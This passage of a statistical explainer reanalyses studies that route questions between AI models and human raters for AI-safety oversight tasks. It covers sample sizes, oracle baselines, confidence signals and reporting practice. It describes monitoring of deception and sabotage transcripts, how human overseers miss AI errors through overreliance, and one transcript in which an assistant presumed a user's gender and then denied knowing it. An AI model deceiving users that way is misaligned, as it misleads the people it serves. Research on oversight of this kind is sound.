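$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases. For the running example, with one recorded attempt by each party and independent errors within each kind, the requirements are:

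| Comparison | True difference | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy deferring B and D against random deferral at 40% | 0.074 | 100 |
| Same policy against model-only | 0.07 | 190 |
| Same policy against the rejection oracle | 0.06 | 390 |
| Same policy against the rule that also defers C | 0.03 | 890 |
| Rejection oracle against model-only | 0.01 | 24,000 |

A study with 200 cases can therefore show that this policy chooses better than chance and will probably show that it beats the model alone. It will often fail to detect a difference between the policy and the rejection oracle, but that wouldn't mean the two are equally good.

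### A table worth copying

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* reports its deferral results in an unusually complete form. In that study, a small model answers questions about medical trials and passes some of them to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B-it. The author registered the four deferral rates before running the test. These are the combined accuracies, with the two models' separate scores added as the first and last rows:

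| Answers deferred | Least confident first | Learned rule | Random (expected) | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9269 | 0.9269 | 0.9269 | 0.9269 |
| 10% | 0.9335 | 0.9335 | 0.9218 | 0.9573 |
| 20% | 0.9171 | 0.9163 | 0.9166 | 0.9573 |
| 30% | 0.8966 | 0.8966 | 0.9114 | 0.9573 |
| 50% | 0.8768 | 0.8777 | 0.9011 | 0.9573 |
| 100% | 0.8752 | 0.8752 | 0.8752 | 0.8752 |

The oracle column is flat because Gemma was right and the small model wrong on only 37 of the 1,218 test questions. The oracle defers those 37 (3%) first. It can then defer the questions that both models got right or both got wrong without changing accuracy. Once the deferral rate passes about 92%, it has to start deferring the 100 questions that the small model got right and Gemma got wrong. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* describes this order in general. Rabanser and colleagues draw an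 ideal curve that never falls, because they assume the larger model makes no mistakes that the smaller one avoids. That assumption is false here and would be false for most human reviewers.

When the rule defers the least confident answers first, the first tenth of deferrals gains 8 correct answers and the second tenth loses 20. By 30% the rule is well below random deferral, although the small model's confidence is quite informative. Its AUGRC of 0.0105 implies an AUROC of about 0.88 and a PRR of about 0.77 in the version that replaces rejected answers with correct ones. With linear interpolation between the points in the table, the same confidence score closes about −18% of the gap between random deferral and the hindsight oracle. The questions on which the small model has low confidence are mostly ones that Gemma answers even less accurately, like kind E.

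The paper doesn't claim a gain at 10% because it has no interval for the difference. The separate intervals, 0.9160 to 0.9492 with deferral and 0.9089 to 0.9426 without, overlap heavily, but they can't show whether there was a gain because both come from the same questions. That depends on how many answers the deferrals changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If they corrected 12 and spoiled 4, the interval for the net gain of 8 would just exclude zero. If they corrected 20 and spoiled 12, the net gain would still be 8, but the interval would include zero, and confirming a gain of that size would take about 4,800 questions. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, which is slightly optimistic because the questions come from only 333 articles, so the paper resamples whole articles.

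At every deferral rate, the paired intervals comparing the learned rule with the confidence rule lie between a loss of 0.0048 and a gain of 0.0041, so the learned rule added little or nothing. These intervals are far narrower than the interval around either rule's score.

### What to report

- The model-only and human-only scores on the same cases, and the better standalone model if there is one.
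- The deferral cost c, its unit, and the results at several values of it.
- The policy's value at its frozen threshold, with the deferral rate and cost that actually occurred.
- The full curve against the actual deferral rate, with random deferral as its expected value and the frozen threshold marked.
- The best-threshold rejection oracle, with the number of attempts behind each estimate of m(x) and the rate at which it peaks.
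- The full-information rule if the data allow an estimate of h(x), and any hindsight oracle under its own name.
- How the sweep handled tied scores.
- Any area or ratio with its formula, the range it covers, and what it assumes about rejected cases.
- A paired interval for each difference that the study claims, and the units it resampled (cases, patients, articles or people).
- The smallest difference that the test set could reliably detect.
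- Which thresholds, rates and comparisons the researchers fixed before seeing the test results.

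## Two studies of human-AI oversight read against the baselines

People who oversee AI models often have to judge single answers, such as whether a claim is true or whether an agent's transcript shows sabotage. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing this work between people and an AI can improve accuracy. The AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, and majority votes among human raters correctly judged 80.6%. When people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Giving people 280 sentences at random would have yielded 86.7%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the 1.6-point gain over the AI alone is probably slightly too high, although a range of other thresholds also beat the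 AI.

Rishub Jain then directed two broader projects, published in May and October 2026, in which combining people and AI helped much less. Neither subtracts anything for people's time, so c is zero below unless stated otherwise.

### The May study: four more right answers

The May study drew 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, puzzles, fact lookup, and three sets of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving or manipulating someone. GPT-5-mini and 420 lay people recruited online answered the questions. Three people answered each one, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The test results leave out one fact-lookup source, on which accuracy was already above 98%. The study used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set up the routing rules, and the other 60% (952 questions) as the test set.

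They compared three rules. The first sent a question to people when the model's confidence was below a threshold. The second added a threshold on the people's confidence. The third sent a question to people only if the model's confidence was both below a threshold and lower than the people's.

The model alone scored 68.9%, people alone scored 49.9%, and the three rules scored 69.2%, 69.3% and 69.3%. The headline result is the best of the three rules' scores. It is 0.4 points above the model alone, or 660 right answers instead of 656. Three of the four extra right answers came from a single fact-lookup dataset.

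People were right and the model was wrong on 85 questions, but routing sent only 9 of these to people. Since the net gain was four correct answers, routing must also have replaced five right answers with wrong ones. A paired 95% interval for the gain, based on those counts, runs from about −0.4 to +1.2 percentage points.

The researchers had planned for a gain as large as the one Jain and colleagues found, and calculated that detecting it would take 1,500 questions. Their test set was smaller, and the gain they found was a quarter of the size they had planned for. They estimated their power to detect that smaller gain at 5.4%, which matches a calculation that treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions. A paired test would have had about 19% power, which is still poor.

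### Beating random deferral but barely beating the model

Between 93% and 99% of the questions stayed with the model. If the best rule deferred 5%, random deferral at the same rate would have scored

$$0.95\times 68.9\% + 0.05\times 49.9\% \approx 67.95\%.$$

Routing therefore beat random deferral by about 1.4 points, more than three times its lead over the model alone. If 48 questions were deferred at random, people would correct about 4 of the model's answers and change about 13 from right to wrong, a net loss of 9. With routing, they corrected 9 and changed 5 from right to wrong, a net gain of 4. The difference of 13 answers is more than three standard deviations of a random draw at any deferral rate that fits the published figures.

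The model's confidence clearly helped to choose which questions to defer. But people were 19 points less accurate than the model, so deferring to them lowered accuracy a lot on average, and good selection helped mostly by avoiding that loss.

The raters earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per question. Paying three people to answer 48 questions would therefore also cost about £107, or £27 for each of the four extra right answers. Any deferral cost above about 0.08 units of reward would cancel the gain.

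A hindsight oracle, which is counted as correct whenever either of the two is right, scored 77.8%. The researchers also tried every confidence threshold on the test set, and the best scored 69.5%. Choosing the threshold in advance therefore lost at most two or three correct answers. Even the best threshold left nearly all of the gap to 77.8%.

They collected assisted human answers only for questions on which the model had low confidence. The test set had 122 of these, and the model alone scored 37.7% on them:

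| How people answered | People alone | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 35.2% | 53.3% |
| Shown the model's two likeliest answers | 38.5% | 51.6% |
| Given sub-questions, most already answered by the model | 29.5% | 52.5% |

The best routing with unassisted people scored 41.8%. Seeing the model's answers made people more accurate but lowered the oracle's score, which can happen if people copy the model. The drop was only two questions, though, and the oracle's score rose when the researchers counted individual answers instead of majority votes. The October study had far more data on this.

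### Opportunity and risk

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions (one without help and two with AI assistance), giving 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The human answer, which Shi and colleagues call a committee answer, is the most common of the three. The AI answer is the most common of five samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

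Sonnet scored 65.3% on all the questions, unassisted committees 62.5%, and a hindsight oracle 78.0%. Shi and colleagues analyse the gap with two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of questions on which the human is right and the AI wrong, so deferring corrects an error. The risk, R, is the share on which the AI is right and the human wrong, so deferring creates one. Their values follow from the three scores, and the same can be done for the May study:

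| Who was right | May study, 952 questions | October study, 3,957 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the human (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Neither | 22.2% | 22.0% |

The oracle is right on every question that the AI gets right, plus the opportunity. It is equally right on every question that the human gets right, plus the risk:

$$O = \Pr(\text{AI right})+\Omega = \Pr(\text{human right})+R.$$

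In the October study, this is 65.3 + 12.7 = 62.5 + 15.5 = 78.0. Subtracting the higher of the two single scores leaves the smaller remainder, so the oracle's gain over the better single source is

$$O-\max\{\Pr(\text{AI right}),\Pr(\text{human right})\}=\min\{\Omega,R\}=12.7 \text{ points}.$$

The committees were right on only 37% of the cases Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those cases, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. The errors overlap partly because some datasets are harder for both.

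### What the 78.0% ceiling measures

A rule based only on whether Sonnet's recorded answer was right keeps every right answer and defers every wrong one. It scores 65.3% from the answers it keeps and 12.7% from the errors people correct, which is again 78.0%. Using the human's result as well adds nothing when deferral has no penalty and each question has one recorded result of 0 or 1. With a penalty of c = 0.05 per deferral, the rule that uses both results scores 77.4%, because it defers only the 12.7% of questions that Sonnet gets wrong and people get right. The rule that uses only Sonnet's result defers all 34.7% that Sonnet gets wrong and scores 76.3%.

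The 78.0% is therefore a hindsight score, not the score of a rejection oracle that knows expected reward. Chen proved for language models that, with only one stored answer per question, the estimated score for the best choice made in advance equals the hindsight score, so such data can't show how far apart the two true scores are.

Results on Attune, one of the eight datasets, show how much a hindsight score can depend on luck. Raters picked which of two replies a user had preferred. On the test questions, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and committees 46.1%, which is no better than guessing, yet the oracle scored 70.4%. If coin flips replaced the committees' answers, they would on average be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and the oracle would score 76.7%.

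A different experiment gives an idea of how much an oracle's gain can shrink when its choices are tested on fresh samples. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), an oracle chose how many answers a small language model should vote over on each science problem. When its choices were scored on the same samples used to make them, the oracle gained 14 points with one model and 17 with another. The paper estimates the realistic gains at 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

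### A negative average despite choosing on the test set

Shi and colleagues used 794 questions for training and 3,163 for testing. Their main rules measure the AI's confidence by how many of its five samples agree, and the people's by how many of the three raters agree. The "compare" rule follows the more confident side. The threshold rule uses the AI's confidence alone, and the third rule combines both in a logistic regression. These are the test accuracies:

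| Pairing | AI alone | People alone | Compare | Threshold | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, unassisted people | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini, unassisted people | 64.9% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemini, people assisted by Gemini | 64.9% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 65.1% | 64.2% |

With unassisted people, the best rules beat the AI by about 0.9 points, and the paired intervals exclude zero. In the last row, the compare rule beats Gemini by 1.3 points but scores below the assisted people working alone.

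Shi and colleagues also examined 260 routing configurations. For each one they kept whichever rule scored best on the test set, and the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

Choosing the winner on the test set favours routing, so luck could explain an average of +0.3 but not one of −0.3. However, the better single source is also identified from the test results, which favours the baseline where the two sources are close, as on the deception dataset Liar's Bench (46.9% for people and 46.6% for Sonnet).

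The average could not have been negative if "always use the AI" and "always use people" had been among the candidate rules in every configuration. Their absence lowered the score on SafeAgentBench, the household-robot dataset. People scored 84.7% there and Sonnet 78.3%, but the compare rule scored 79.3%, better than the AI but 5.4 points worse than always using people. Using people for SafeAgentBench and Liar's Bench, and Sonnet for the other six datasets, would have scored 68.1% overall, about the same as the best router. That choice relies on the test results, but the 6.4-point gap between people and Sonnet on SafeAgentBench is large enough that a modest training sample would probably have revealed it.

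### Why the rules missed the opportunity

Both teams blame weak confidence signals. In the May study, the model's average confidence was 0.77 on questions that only it got right, 0.65 on questions that only people got right, and 0.52 on questions that both got wrong. Low confidence therefore occurred mostly on questions like kind E in the running example, where deferring doesn't help. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

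The October study also has the problem of kinds C and D. When at most three of Sonnet's five samples agreed, people won the disagreements on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, 33 to 17, but lost 17 to 11 on a set of reasoning puzzles. At the same level of model uncertainty, deferring to people was therefore the better choice on CulturalBench but the worse one on the puzzles.

Sonnet was also often confidently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, the compare rule failed to use 39 correct human refusals because Sonnet's answers were unanimous. Across the three datasets on robot safety, deception and sabotage, the compare rule and two versions of a router that read only the question all missed the same roughly 59% of the available corrections.

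Routing between AI models has similar limits. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. It suggests that routers need evidence from an initial attempt at the question, because the question alone doesn't show which model will fail.

The content of a model's answer may sometimes be a better guide to when to defer than the model's confidence in it. Each CulturalBench question offers several statements to mark true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed with its answer, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. Deferring to people whenever Sonnet marked more than one would have added 73 correct answers, or 2.3 points over the whole test set, more than twice the gain of the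 best router. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the test questions, so it needs checking on new ones. The gain might not require people, since 93% of the questions have exactly one true statement and the prompt could include that fact.

The other explanation is that assisted people repeat the AI's errors. Raters who saw Sonnet's most likely answers were 10.7 points more accurate than unassisted raters on questions Sonnet got right, and 12.6 points less accurate on those it got wrong. For raters who received sub-questions partly answered by Gemini, the differences were +17.5 and −10.8 points. In one transcript, an assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, but only one of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions did.

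Routing removes much of the benefit of assistance because it already uses the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of questions. The AI gets many of these right, so better human answers there change little. But on questions Sonnet got wrong, assistance still lowered the combined accuracy by 7.2 points. The loss with Gemini's sub-questions was 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero. Jain and colleagues found that people avoided this overreliance when they saw only search results and evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

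These comparisons between groups of raters are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random. The researchers also describe two mistakes they caught in their human baseline. On one dataset, leftover early data gave unassisted committees about seven votes per question instead of three, which made them look more accurate. On another, the software discarded 26% of unassisted answers over formatting but almost none of the answers from people given sub-questions.

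### The baselines both studies lack

Neither study reports accuracy under random deferral. The October threshold rule with Sonnet defers 9.6% of questions, and deferring the same share at random would give 66.8% accuracy. The rule reaches 67.8%, which is 1.0 point above random deferral and 0.7 points above Sonnet alone. These leads are close because people in the October study were nearly as accurate as Sonnet, unlike in the May study.

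Neither study includes a penalty for deferring. The same threshold rule gains about 0.07 per deferred question, so a penalty of that size would cancel its lead. The compare and logistic rules also need the raters' answers before deciding, so the share of questions on which the human answer is chosen understates the human work.

A best-threshold rejection oracle would help researchers decide what to improve. If it scored close to 68% with Sonnet, better confidence signals would help little, and they would need information about the people instead. A much higher score would mean that better confidence signals were worth pursuing. Building the oracle requires several fresh sets of five samples per question, because the answer being scored is a vote of five samples.

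Shi and colleagues came close to this with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions from the May study. They used four samples to predict whether a fifth would be right, with an AUROC of 0.86. This was considerably better than the 0.70 from the model's usual confidence signal, agreement among five samples. They never used this predictor to route questions, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

The full-information rule would also require an estimate of h(x), the human's expected reward, and three ratings per question are too few to provide one. The nearest attempt is a probe that uses Qwen's internal activity to predict whether people will do better than the model. Using the probe sent 95.8% of the more than 3,000 test questions to people and produced 13 more correct answers than people alone. With better estimates of h(x), researchers could tell whether the gain is so small because the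 probe is poor or because the questions contain too little information to predict who will do better.
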